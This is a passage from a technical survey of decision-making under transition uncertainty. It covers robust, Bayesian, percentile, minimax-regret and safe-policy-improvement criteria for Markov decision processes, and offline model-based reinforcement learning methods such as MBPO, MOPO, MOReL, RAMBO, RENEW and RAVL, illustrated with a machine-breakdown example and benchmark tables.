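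In the second test, described in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong simulated a flight of 360 nautical miles with a possible storm across the direct route. The usual practice was to avoid the whole area of a predicted storm, even though it often turned out to be clear. Their planner instead chose a new heading every 15 minutes, when updated weather information arrived, so the aircraft could fly towards the area and turn aside only if necessary.

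The example assumed records of 100 periods that began with a storm and 100 that began without one. The storm continued in 80 of the periods that began with one, and a new storm formed in 25 of the others. The plug-in planner took 0.80 and 0.25 as the true probabilities. The robust planner used a likelihood set around these estimates.

| Strategy | Delay as a share of the direct flight time |
|---|---|
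| Avoid the whole area | 51.5% |
| Plug-in policy, probabilities exactly right | 8.02% |
| Plug-in policy, probabilities uncertain | at least 25.1% |

Nilim and colleagues report that when the probabilities were uncertain, the robust policy had almost 10% less delay than the plug-in policy. Most of the improvement over the usual practice therefore came from planning with probabilities, and robustness added a smaller gain. The robust policy took 8.32 seconds to compute, compared with 3.83 for the plug-in policy.

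The test involved one aircraft and one storm, and no real flights. The likelihood set also accounted only for the sampling error in 200 observations, but the forecasts of the time had larger problems. According to figures that Nilim and colleagues cite, about three quarters of predicted storms did not occur, and only 28% of the storms that occurred had been predicted.

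## How cautious should a policy be, and what are the alternatives to the worst case?

A robust planner runs the machine slowly until 227 fast trials have finished without a failure. If the factory stops testing before then, the planner keeps the machine slow, and the factory never gets the extra earnings from running a safe machine fast.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, list the usual complaints about worst-case planning. The policy may be mediocre under every plausible transition function. The policy also depends heavily on the uncertainty set, which modellers often choose ad hoc. Finally, the method treats P̂ like any other member of the set, although P̂ may be close to P.

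Rectangular sets add to the problem because the planner has to allow for every probability taking its worst value at once, as Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues point out in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*. Sometimes the probabilities cannot all take their worst values together, as with settings A and B, whose risks added up to a known total.

More often the worst case is very unlikely. Suppose a factory has ten machines with unrelated breakdown risks, and each has passed twenty fast trials. To cover all ten at 95% confidence, a robust planner lets each machine's breakdown probability p be as high as 0.233, which makes fast running worth 3.7 per machine. But good and bad machines partly offset each other. If every p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the trials, the chance that fast running is worth less than 10 per machine on average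 is only about 5%.

### What caution costs on average

*A Robust Approach to Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, by Paschalidis and Kang, gives an example from pricing. A network can carry 15 calls, and its operator sets the fee for the next call according to how many are in progress. At a fee of u, calls arrive at a rate of λ₀ − 5u. The operator expects λ₀ to be 60 but knows only that it lies between 50 and 70. Paschalidis and Kang report that the best fees for the expected demand earn 157.3 if demand is as expected, and that the fees chosen for the worst case earn at least 117.5. The other two values in the table come from solving their model for the remaining combinations of fees and demand.

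| Fees chosen for | Revenue if λ₀ = 60 | Revenue if λ₀ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 157.3 | 105.6 |
| Worst case | 146.8 | 117.5 |

The worst-case fees lose 7% if the estimate is right and gain 11% if demand is as low as the set allows. Xu and Mannor found a similar tradeoff in a machine-maintenance problem where only the running costs were uncertain, not the transitions. The most cautious policy raised the expected cost from 16.79 to 18.76 and lowered the worst-case cost from 29.28 to 25.68.

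Defenders of robust planning reply that the planner can choose a smaller uncertainty set. When Paschalidis and Kang halved the range of λ₀, the guaranteed revenue rose to 137.1. They then drew 1,000 values of λ₀ from the full range, and the policy earned at least 137.1 for about 75% of them.

The planner can also use several nested sets at once, each with its own confidence level. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do this by planning for the worst probability distribution consistent with all the levels. After twenty trials without failure, the machine's p is at most 0.034 with 50% confidence and at most 0.139 with 95% confidence. The worst distribution puts 50% of the probability on 0.034, 45% on 0.139 and the remaining 5% on certain breakdown. Fast running is then worth 8.6, compared with 5.5 when the planner considers only the 95% limit.

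Another way to make the policy less cautious is to change the shape of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément covers several non-rectangular sets, including "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how many states can depart from the estimate. For the ten machines, the planner's choice can depend on a similar limit, and the trials do not show what that limit should be. If at most two machines can be worse than their flawless records suggest, fast running is worth 16.7 per machine and the planner chooses it. If the limit is three, fast running is worth 15.1 and the planner runs them slowly.

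There are two further reasons to plan for the worst case. Rectangular robust problems are fast to solve, whereas most of the alternatives are NP-hard. The possible loss from changing policy may also be larger than the possible gain. After twenty trials, for example, switching to fast running could gain at most 4 but could lose 10.5 within the 95% set.

### Averaging over the plausible transition functions

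A Bayesian planner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible transition functions, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. It then picks the policy with the highest value averaged over the posterior. With a uniform prior on p and n trials without failure, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, so the average value of fast running is

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.05 + 0.95p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

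For n = 20 this is 12.4, so the planner runs the machine slowly. The average first exceeds 16 after 62 trials.

Averaging the probabilities instead of the values gives a different answer. The posterior mean of p after twenty trials is 1/22, and a machine with that p is worth 10.7 at the fast setting. The average of the values is higher because value rises steeply as p approaches zero. A planner that uses the mean probability waits for 75 trials before choosing the fast setting, so the two methods choose different settings after 62 to 74 trials without failure.

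If the prior is right, the posterior average is free of the optimizer's curse. The Bayesian planner can therefore add nine more fast settings without needing longer trials of each, which the robust planner can't do. But the guarantee holds only on average. When the Bayesian planner switches to fast running, it still assigns a 43% probability to slow running being better.

The result also depends on the prior. Someone whose prior is equivalent to 42 earlier trials without failure would switch after 20 new ones. A prior also doesn't correct for confounded data, because the posterior converges to the same wrong probability as the estimate from counts.

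The average over the posterior is easy to compute when only one number is unknown. It is harder with many states because the same unknown P governs every step, so the planner can't use the Bellman equation to work backwards one state at a time. A common approach is to replace the posterior with a finite list of candidate models.

Such a list can also come from experts or publications that disagree. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. If model m has weight λₘ, the planner looks for the policy with the highest weighted value

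W(π) = Σ λₘ · Vₘ(π), summed over models m

Suppose p is 0.01 according to the machine's manual and 0.05 according to an insurer's records. If the planner weights the two estimates equally, fast running is worth 13.5. Fast running becomes the better choice only when the manual's estimate gets more than about 88% of the weight.

Finding the best deterministic policy for a weighted list of models is NP-hard. The method in *Decomposition Methods* first finds the best policy for each model separately, which gives an upper limit on the weighted value. It then requires the same action in every model, one state and period at a time, and abandons any partial policy whose upper limit is below the value of the best complete policy found so far. Steimle and colleagues tested it on 480 small machine-maintenance problems, none with more than eight states. With five minutes per problem, it solved 409 to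 within 1% of the best value, while two methods based on standard integer programming solved 50.

The extra work of planning with several candidate models was often unnecessary, because a single MDP with averaged probabilities gave nearly the same value when the models were similar. The choice of average, worst case or regret as the objective also mattered less in those problems.

### Choosing a confidence level

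A *percentile criterion* lies between the average and the worst case. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, present it as a way to balance optimistic and pessimistic views, and they develop it further in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The planner chooses a policy π and the largest number y such that

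Prob( V(π) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, the policy earns at least y across models that hold 95% of the posterior probability. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the criterion becomes worst-case planning when the confidence level is 1 (ε = 0).

For one machine and a uniform prior, a planner using the 50% level switches to fast running after 52 trials without failure. It switches after 121 at the 80% level and after 226 at the 95% level. The 95% figure almost matches the robust planner's 227 because there is only one unknown. With the ten unrelated machines, the percentile criterion applies to their total value, so it accounts for good and bad machines offsetting each other. About 100 trials per machine are then enough, compared with 401 for the robust planner.

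Optimizing a percentile of performance is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's approximation, which replaces the percentile with a simpler function of the policy. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where N is the number of trials of the least-tried action in any state. This bound doesn't help if some action has never been tried in some state, which is common in hospital records. The simpler function can also have many local maxima, although Delage and Mannor found useful policies with general-purpose search methods.

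*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses robust MDPs as a fast approximation to the percentile problem, rather than treating worst-case planning as the aim. It also bounds how much value the approximation loses compared with the exact solution.

A percentile does not depend on how bad the values beyond it are. At the 95% level, a policy worth 17 under 96% of the posterior and 0 under the rest ranks above one certain to be worth 16. A planner who cares about the policy's value in the remaining 4% needs another criterion.

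### Regret, and weighing the estimate against the worst case

A policy's *regret* under a transition function is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that transition function:

regret(π, P) = max over policies π′ of V(π′, P) − V(π, P)

The *minimax regret* criterion picks the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. It counts losses and also missed opportunities, which the worst-case criterion ignores. After twenty trials, running slowly has a regret of up to 4, because the machine might be unbreakable, and running fast has a regret of up to 10.5. A planner that must choose one speed and keep it would therefore choose slow. It would choose fast if it had seen 84 trials without failure, because the largest regret of running fast would then be below 4. Regret is measured against the best policy for the same P, so a policy with low regret may still earn very little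 if every policy does badly under P.

Xu and Mannor propose a more direct compromise, which is to maximise

λ · (value under P̂) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case value)

When only the rewards are uncertain, the algorithm computes the best policy for every λ from 0 to 1 in one run, so the planner can see all the possible tradeoffs before choosing λ. With λ = 1/2, the machine's planner switches after 84 trials, as it does under minimax regret. This agreement is a coincidence of the example, where P̂ is also the best case and the value of slow running is certain.

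Uncertain transitions make this compromise much harder, because the best policy may need to remember how it reached a state. In Xu and Mannor's example, a planner in a certain state chooses between a safe reward of 5 and a gamble worth 8 under P̂ and 4 in the worst case. On one route, the process reaches this state under both P̂ and the worst case, so both values count and the planner gambles, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. On another route, the process reaches the state only in the worst case, so only the worst-case values count and the planner takes the safe 5 over the gamble's 4.

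### Breaking ties between robust policies

Several policies may share the best worst-case value but differ in value under other transition probabilities. Suppose setting A breaks the machine with probability exactly 0.01, while the probability for setting B is between 0 and 0.01. Running the machine fast is worth 16.81 in the worst case with either setting, so a robust planner ranks them equally, although B is never worse and may be better.

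In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) require a policy to have the highest worst-case value and also to be *undominated*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every transition function in the set and better under at least one. They prove that such a policy exists for every s-rectangular set.

One algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps every policy that ties for the best worst-case value. Among these, it keeps the policies with the highest value under the most favourable transition function. If several remain, it compares how fast their values improve as the transition probabilities move away from the worst case.

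The new method was tested on grids where a robot could slip. Each direction had two actions, one with a known probability of slipping and one whose probability was known only to be no higher. On a grid of 10,000 squares, a standard tool called PRISM picked the better action in 21% to 85% of states, depending mainly on which action the model file listed first. The new method picked it in every state and increased the computing time from about 50 seconds to about 55. On the smallest grid, the time rose from about 2 seconds to about 4.

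Best-effort choice keeps the worst-case guarantee, but it helps only when policies tie exactly. It would not make the machine's planner switch sooner, because slow running alone has the best worst case until trial 227. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly tied.

### How the criteria differ on the same data

The table shows how many consecutive fast trials without failure each planner needs before it runs the machine fast.

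| Criterion | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1 |
| Percentile, 50% | 52 |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 62 |
| Minimax regret over the 95% set | 84 |
| Equal weight on P̂ and the worst case | 84 |
| Percentile, 95% | 226 |
| Robust, 95% set | 227 |

If p is really 0.05, a machine survives 62 trials about 4% of the time and 227 trials about once in 100,000. The robust planner is therefore far less likely to make a harmful switch, but it also takes much longer to recognise a safe machine.

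Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, propose a way to decide how much caution is worthwhile. They treat each planning method as a rule that turns any data set into a policy. Before seeing any data, the analyst calculates how well each rule would perform on average under every possible P. The analyst can then optimise the size of the uncertainty set.

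One illustration is an urn that holds an unknown share of black balls. A player draws 50 balls with replacement, guesses the share, and loses the square of the error. The guess is a weighted average of the observed share and one half. The rule with the best worst case gives the observed share a weight of about 0.87, and the rule with the best average under a uniform prior gives it about 0.96. Each does better by its own standard than the plain estimate, which gives the observed share a weight of 1.

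The same calculation for the machine after 100 trials gives each rule's expected value, including the runs in which some trials fail.

| True p | Plug-in | Bayesian | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.06 | 17.37 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 15.39 | 15.80 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 15.79 | 15.97 | 16 |

The robust rule always runs the machine slowly here, because no result from 100 trials is strong enough for it to choose the fast speed. It has the best worst case, but to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.7, it gives up about 2 when the machine is safe. The plug-in rule has the smallest maximum regret of the three, at 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the Bayesian rule and 4 for the robust one. With only two speeds and 100 trials, even a naive planner rarely makes a serious mistake. More settings would put the plug-in rule at a disadvantage because of the optimizer's curse.

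### Improving on the policy already in use

A hospital or company usually already has a policy, and its managers may care more about not making things worse than about any of these criteria. In *safe policy improvement*, the planner adopts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the current one, the *baseline*, under every plausible transition function.

The obvious test compares separate bounds. It accepts the new policy if its worst-case value is at least the baseline's best-case value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue that this test is too strict, because it judges the two policies under different transition functions although only one can be true. They instead maximise the smallest gain:

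max over policies π of [ min over Q in the set of ( V(π, Q) − V(π_B, Q) ) ]

where π_B is the baseline. Keeping the baseline gives a gain of 0, so the result is never negative, and the new policy is safe as long as the set contains P.

Suppose a factory already runs its machine fast after twenty trials without failure, and could also sell a spare part for 0.5 without affecting the machine. Selling is better by 0.5 whatever p is. But a test that bounds the two policies separately compares the new policy's worst-case value, 5.5 + 0.5 = 6, with the baseline's best-case value, 20, and so rejects the sale. In Petrik and colleagues' example, the new policy is worth 11 when the baseline is worth 10, and −9 when the baseline is worth −10. The gain is 1 in both cases, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy. It can also reject an identical copy of the baseline, because a policy's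 worst-case value can be lower than its own best-case value.

Comparing gains also lets the planner improve the policy in well-understood states and keep the baseline elsewhere. The best policy may have to be randomized. In another of their examples, one change gains 1 under the first of two transition functions and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gains 1/2 on average under both transition functions.

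This criterion favours the policy already in place. After one failure in twenty trials, a 90% interval for p runs from 0.003 to 0.216, which includes values on both sides of the threshold of 0.013. A factory will therefore keep running its machine at the current speed, whether slow or fast. If p is 0.05, a factory that runs its machine fast continues to lose 5.74, but it is no worse off than before.

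The exact problem is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. Finding the worst case means choosing a single transition function that lowers the new policy's value while raising the baseline's, and the two policies may visit the same states. This difficulty disappears if the planner knows the baseline's transitions exactly, because the baseline's value is then a constant and an ordinary robust MDP solves the problem. A factory that has always run slowly is in this situation, so it would wait for the same 227 trials.

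Petrik and colleagues turn this special case into an approximate method that assumes the transitions of the baseline's actions are known without error. They argue that a company usually has plenty of data on its current policy, and that errors in those transitions tend to affect the baseline and the new policy alike. But if there is little data on the baseline, the approximation weakens the safety guarantee.

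Petrik and colleagues tested the approximate method on a grid that represents customers using a website, and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The physics of the battery is well known, so only the transitions between ten price levels were uncertain, not those of all 1,000 state-action pairs. With few samples, the plug-in policy on the grid could do much worse than the baseline. The approximate method improved on the baseline there even when the model error was large. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results are averages of only five runs. The grid data came from random actions instead of the baseline policy, so the method did well there even without the plentiful baseline data that Petrik and colleagues use to justify it.

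## What can be done when the transition model is a large neural network?

Robust, Bayesian and percentile planning all start from a table of counts or a few unknown numbers. A walking robot has no such table because its state, a list of joint angles and speeds, almost never repeats exactly. Each recorded state-action pair therefore usually has a single trial, which is too few for confidence formulas to be useful. With two possible next states, for example, the 95% L1 ball has a radius of 2.7. The largest possible L1 distance between two distributions is 2, so the ball contains every distribution.

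A neural network learns a function that predicts the outcome of any state and action, even for pairs unlike anything in the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that the data determine the transition estimate only at the recorded pairs. Many networks can fit those pairs equally well yet predict differently elsewhere, and there is no count of observations to show how far to trust any of them.

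Most of the methods below come from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions in the real system. Researchers usually compare them on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. The standard robots are the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. The "random" recordings come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" recordings were made while the medium policy was being trained, and "medium-expert" combines the medium recordings with runs by a fully trained policy. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert.

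### Disagreement in place of counts

The usual substitute for a count is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same dataset but start from different random weights, and often train on different random resamples of it. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it that represents the system's own randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats disagreement between the networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

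Ni and colleagues demonstrated this on a gambling machine with two arms, using records in which nobody had pulled the second arm. The networks agreed closely about the first arm and disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second.

But the networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the machine with two speeds has run twenty fast trials without a failure, and each member estimates p from its own resample of those trials. No resample can contain a failure, so every member estimates p as 0, although the exact 95% upper limit on p from the same data is 0.139. If one of the twenty trials had failed, the members' estimates would tend to differ, because about 36% of resamples would leave out the failure and the others would contain it at least once.

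All members of an ensemble also share any fault in the data or the choice of state. Networks trained on the log of the operators who could feel the machine's heat will all converge to the same low estimate of p, and they will agree more closely as the log grows.

An ensemble can also be too small to reveal the uncertainty. A method by Ni and colleagues relies heavily on differences between ensemble members, and its average score on twelve D4RL data sets fell from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5.

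### Short simulated rollouts

Prediction errors have less time to accumulate if each simulated run, or *rollout*, is short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses short rollouts for this reason. Many earlier methods began every rollout at the start of the task, so reaching the hundredth step took a hundred successive predictions. MBPO picks a state at random from the real recordings, simulates k steps from there under the current policy, and adds the results to the training data. Together, many short rollouts can cover a long task.

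The theory behind MBPO balances two errors. Let ε_π be the largest difference in action probabilities between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's one-step error under the new policy. Both measure misplaced probability. For rewards no larger than 1 in size, the real return falls short of the return calculated with k-step rollouts by at most

2 · [ γᵏ · ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k · ε_m/(1 − γ) ]

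The first term comes from relying on states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second comes from the model's error and grows with every simulated step. Adding a step to a rollout of length k lowers the total as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.95, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is 14 steps.

This formula requires the model's error under the new policy. An earlier version of the bound used only the error under the old policy and added 2ε_π to cover the worst case. Each model step then added more error to the bound than it removed, so the best choice was not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

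On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO after 300,000 real steps matched the performance of a leading model-free method after 3 million. On the Hopper task, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated for the trained Hopper policy, so it did not seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

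MBPO kept collecting real data throughout training, which could expose a bad prediction or an inflated value. Offline learning has no such correction.

### Penalties and halts

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to offline data by changing the reward. Their planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

If u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value is a lower bound on its real value. The policy π̂ with the highest penalised value then satisfies, for every policy π,

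V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ · U(π)

where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u when π runs in the model. The policy that made the recordings should have a small U, since the model learned from its data, so π̂ should do about as well as that policy or better.

For the machine, λ is γ/(1 − γ) = 19 when u measures misplaced probability. After twenty trials without failure, the estimated failure probability is 0 and its upper limit is 0.139, so u is 0.139. The penalised reward for a fast step is 1 − 19 × 0.139 = −1.64, so the planner runs the machine slowly. It would switch to fast after 284 trials without failure, compared with 227 for the robust planner. It needs more trials because the penalty is set as if a breakdown lost the highest possible value, 20, whereas the machine is worth 16 at the point where the robust planner switches.

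A neural network does not supply such a u. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of the ensemble, chose λ by hand, and acknowledged that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. It can also fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A network trained on ten thousand fast steps with a breakdown rate of 0.01 predicts a standard deviation of about 0.1, and more data would not remove the resulting penalty. A network trained on twenty trials without a breakdown could predict almost no spread, which would make the penalty almost zero.

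The penalty nevertheless improved on plain MBPO in 11 of the 12 D4RL data sets in the original tests. It also helped with new tasks. In one, the program had to learn to make HalfCheetah jump while running, using recordings of it running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while plain MBPO averaged 2,971 and MOPO, which adds the penalty, averaged 4,017.

The exception on D4RL was Hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, plain MBPO 56.0 and a program that copied the recorded actions 111.9. On a later version of the benchmark, Ni and colleagues list MOPO at 81.6 on this task and a method without a model at 110.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contain it. The penalty is still in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes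 Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different training algorithm for real robots.

*MOReL* (2020) changes the transitions as well as the reward. It sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a pair counts as unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a set threshold. MOReL sends every unknown pair to an extra state called HALT, which the process never leaves and which carries a large negative reward. If running the machine fast were unknown, the planner would treat it as certain to break the machine and to incur a large penalty.

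Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a halt because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. With a halt, the policy gains nothing from such a detour in the model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halt but removes the penalty attached to it, so a rollout that reaches an unreliable region ends and receives no further reward. This deters the policy only if continuing would have earned a positive return.

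### Planning against the worst model

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, turns the max-min problem into a training procedure. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to lower the policy's value, while requiring the model to keep fitting the recorded data. This changes the model's predictions, whereas penalties and halts leave its predictions in familiar regions unchanged.

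Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use a fixed ensemble as the uncertainty set instead. For each state-action pair, their algorithm computes the next state's value under every member and keeps the lowest. The adversary can pick a different member for each pair, so this is a form of (s,a)-rectangular planning. Each update also keeps the new policy close to the previous one. They prove that the worst-case value never falls between rounds if every step is solved exactly, but neural networks can only approximate those solutions.

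| Method | Average score on 18 D4RL data sets |
|---|---|
| MOReL | 65.1 |
| RAMBO | 68.0 |
| PMDB, an earlier percentile-based method | 88.2 |
| Robust regularised policy iteration | 89.1 |

RAMBO's results varied widely. On HalfCheetah's medium data it scored 77.9, the best of the eight methods compared, but it scored only 1.6 on Walker2d's expert data. The new method's lead over PMDB depends entirely on one data set, Walker2d medium-replay, although it did better than PMDB on 11 of the 18 data sets.

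A comparison within the new method is better evidence that using the worst case helps. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst member with a random one, scores fell on all 18 data sets, typically by about 10% and by 72% on Hopper's random data. Results also varied more between training runs. However, D4RL tests a policy in the same simulator that produced the recordings, so these scores do not measure how well the policies would work if the robot's physics changed.

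Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents under changed physics. They took a trained MBPO policy and added a cautious planner when the agent acts, without retraining any network. At each real step, the planner simulates several possible action sequences. After every simulated step, it shifts the predicted state slightly in the direction that most lowers the state's estimated value, and it ends the rollout if the models in the ensemble disagree too much. It then chooses actions that do well under these disturbances.

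In all tests on Hopper with a different body weight or friction, and on a robot arm called Reacher with different damping or gearing, the method's performance declined less than the original policy's. The developer can set the size of the disturbances after training, but too large a value is harmful. On Hopper with a changed body weight, robustness improved as the radius of the disturbances increased to about 0.075, but had declined at 0.12.

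On Reacher, the method did worse than the original policy when the planner did not cut rollouts short at high disagreement. Herremans and colleagues attribute this to model exploitation. But the value network may also be unreliable in unfamiliar states, and cutting rollouts short avoids both problems. Another weakness is that the planner relies on values learned for normal physics, so it no longer follows the robust Bellman equation when rollouts are longer than one step.

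### Training in many simulators

An engineer with an adjustable simulator can use *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy to cope with many simulator settings. Each simulated run uses a different friction, weight or delay, drawn from ranges the engineer chooses. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with software that widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved.

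Herremans and colleagues point out that domain randomisation still optimises average rather than worst-case performance. If an engineer draws the machine's p uniformly from 0 to 0.02, fast running has an average value of 16.95, and the trained policy runs fast. At p = 0.02, fast running is worth only 14.49, so a robust planner with the same range would run slowly. Slow running is the better choice for about a third of the simulated machines.

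The ranges act as a Bayesian prior, with the same strengths and weaknesses. If the engineer draws p from 0 to 0.1 instead, the average value of fast running is 11.2 and the policy runs slowly. The engineer can set the range without using any data. Randomising the friction also does not protect against a wrong value of gravity that every simulator shares.

In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues moved the method closer to worst-case planning with EPOpt, an algorithm that trains the policy only on the simulated runs with the lowest returns. This protects against bad conditions within the chosen range, but not outside it.

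### Repairing the model from judgements of realism

All these methods adjust the policy to allow for a faulty model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead try to correct the model with RENEW. They argue that pessimism prevents a policy from generalising beyond the data, and that more demonstrations may be expensive or dangerous to collect. People can often recognise an impossible event even if they can't perform the task themselves.

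Their method shows an annotator two simulated transitions and asks which is more realistic. The annotator has to judge realism because judging success could reinforce the model's errors. For example, if one path through a maze reaches the goal in seven steps and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall, someone judging success may prefer the shorter path.

For two single transitions A and B, the method treats the probability that the annotator prefers A as

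P̂(A) / (P̂(A) + P̂(B))

where P̂(A) is the probability that the model gives to A's next state. Training adjusts the model to make the annotator's actual choices more likely, which raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to unrealistic ones.

A comparison provides much less information than an observed transition. Starting from an untrained model, the basic method needed about a million labels to match ordinary training with a thousand transitions. It ended up considerably more accurate than ordinary training in a sliding-tile puzzle, but the two methods had almost equal errors in Sokoban, a box-pushing game.

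RENEW needs fewer labels because it starts with a trained model and requests labels mainly for states where an ensemble's predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 labels.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
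| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing the questions well also preserved the model's existing accuracy. In a Sokoban test with 100,000 labels, questions about random states increased the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026.

In these tests, a program that knew the true transitions, rather than a person, supplied every label without mistakes. The environments were also small. The reported gains are in prediction accuracy, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the link to practical offline learning for later work. RENEW also finds errors through disagreement between networks, so it would rarely request labels where all the networks make the same mistake.

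The method can also make the model underestimate rare events. If an annotator compares a fast step that the machine survives with one that breaks it, and always picks the likelier outcome, they will choose survival every time, and training will push p̂ towards 0 even if the true p is 0.05. The method is therefore better suited to correcting predictions of impossible events, such as walking through walls, than to correcting the probabilities of possible ones.

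### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model error is the main problem in offline learning by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training the same. With no model error, the uncertainty penalty is zero, so their results apply to all methods that differ only in their penalty. They compared MOBILE, the leading penalty method at the time, with their own method, RAVL.

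| Medium-expert data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The penalty method's scores collapsed on Walker2d and on most of the Hopper data. They fell much less on HalfCheetah, and hardly changed on two of its data sets.

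Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts. The program updates a state's value using its value network's estimate for the next state. Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The program uses the values of these *edge-of-reach* states to update earlier ones, but never simulates an action from them, so it never corrects their values.

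Suppose that no policy can achieve a return above 20, but the value network's arbitrary initial estimate for an edge-of-reach state is 100. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1, the preceding state gets a value of 1 + 0.95 × 100 = 96. The policy then learns to move toward the edge-of-reach state, and the inflated values spread to other states.

Two further tests support this explanation. In a simple environment where a point moves on a plane, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states was enough to prevent the failure, although these states made up only 0.4% of those sampled. On D4RL, model errors would have had to produce rewards of around 100 million to explain the inflated values, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

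RAVL trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. The networks disagree most at edge-of-reach states, so the method lowers the values there without penalizing transitions. The usual penalties tend to be high in the same places, because model uncertainty is higher and edge-of-reach states are more common far from the data. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties worked mainly by accident.

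Their evidence for this is strong on Hopper and Walker2d, but it doesn't show that model error is harmless elsewhere. They acknowledge that models of the D4RL robots are highly accurate and that other environments may need protection against both problems. Model error did matter for the two-armed robot trained in generated video, since correcting the video model alone raised the success rate. A developer with a perfect simulator could also run complete episodes in it, which would remove the edge. The failure arises when the program keeps rollouts short to limit model error and has nothing else to correct the values where the rollouts end.

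### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues used long rollouts instead of short ones. Their method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample from a Bayesian posterior. It picks one network for each rollout and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across the networks. The policy can therefore adjust its behaviour in the real system as it learns which network fits best.

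The method has no uncertainty penalty, so it needs another way to control inflated values. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of the starting state is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ · V̂(last state)

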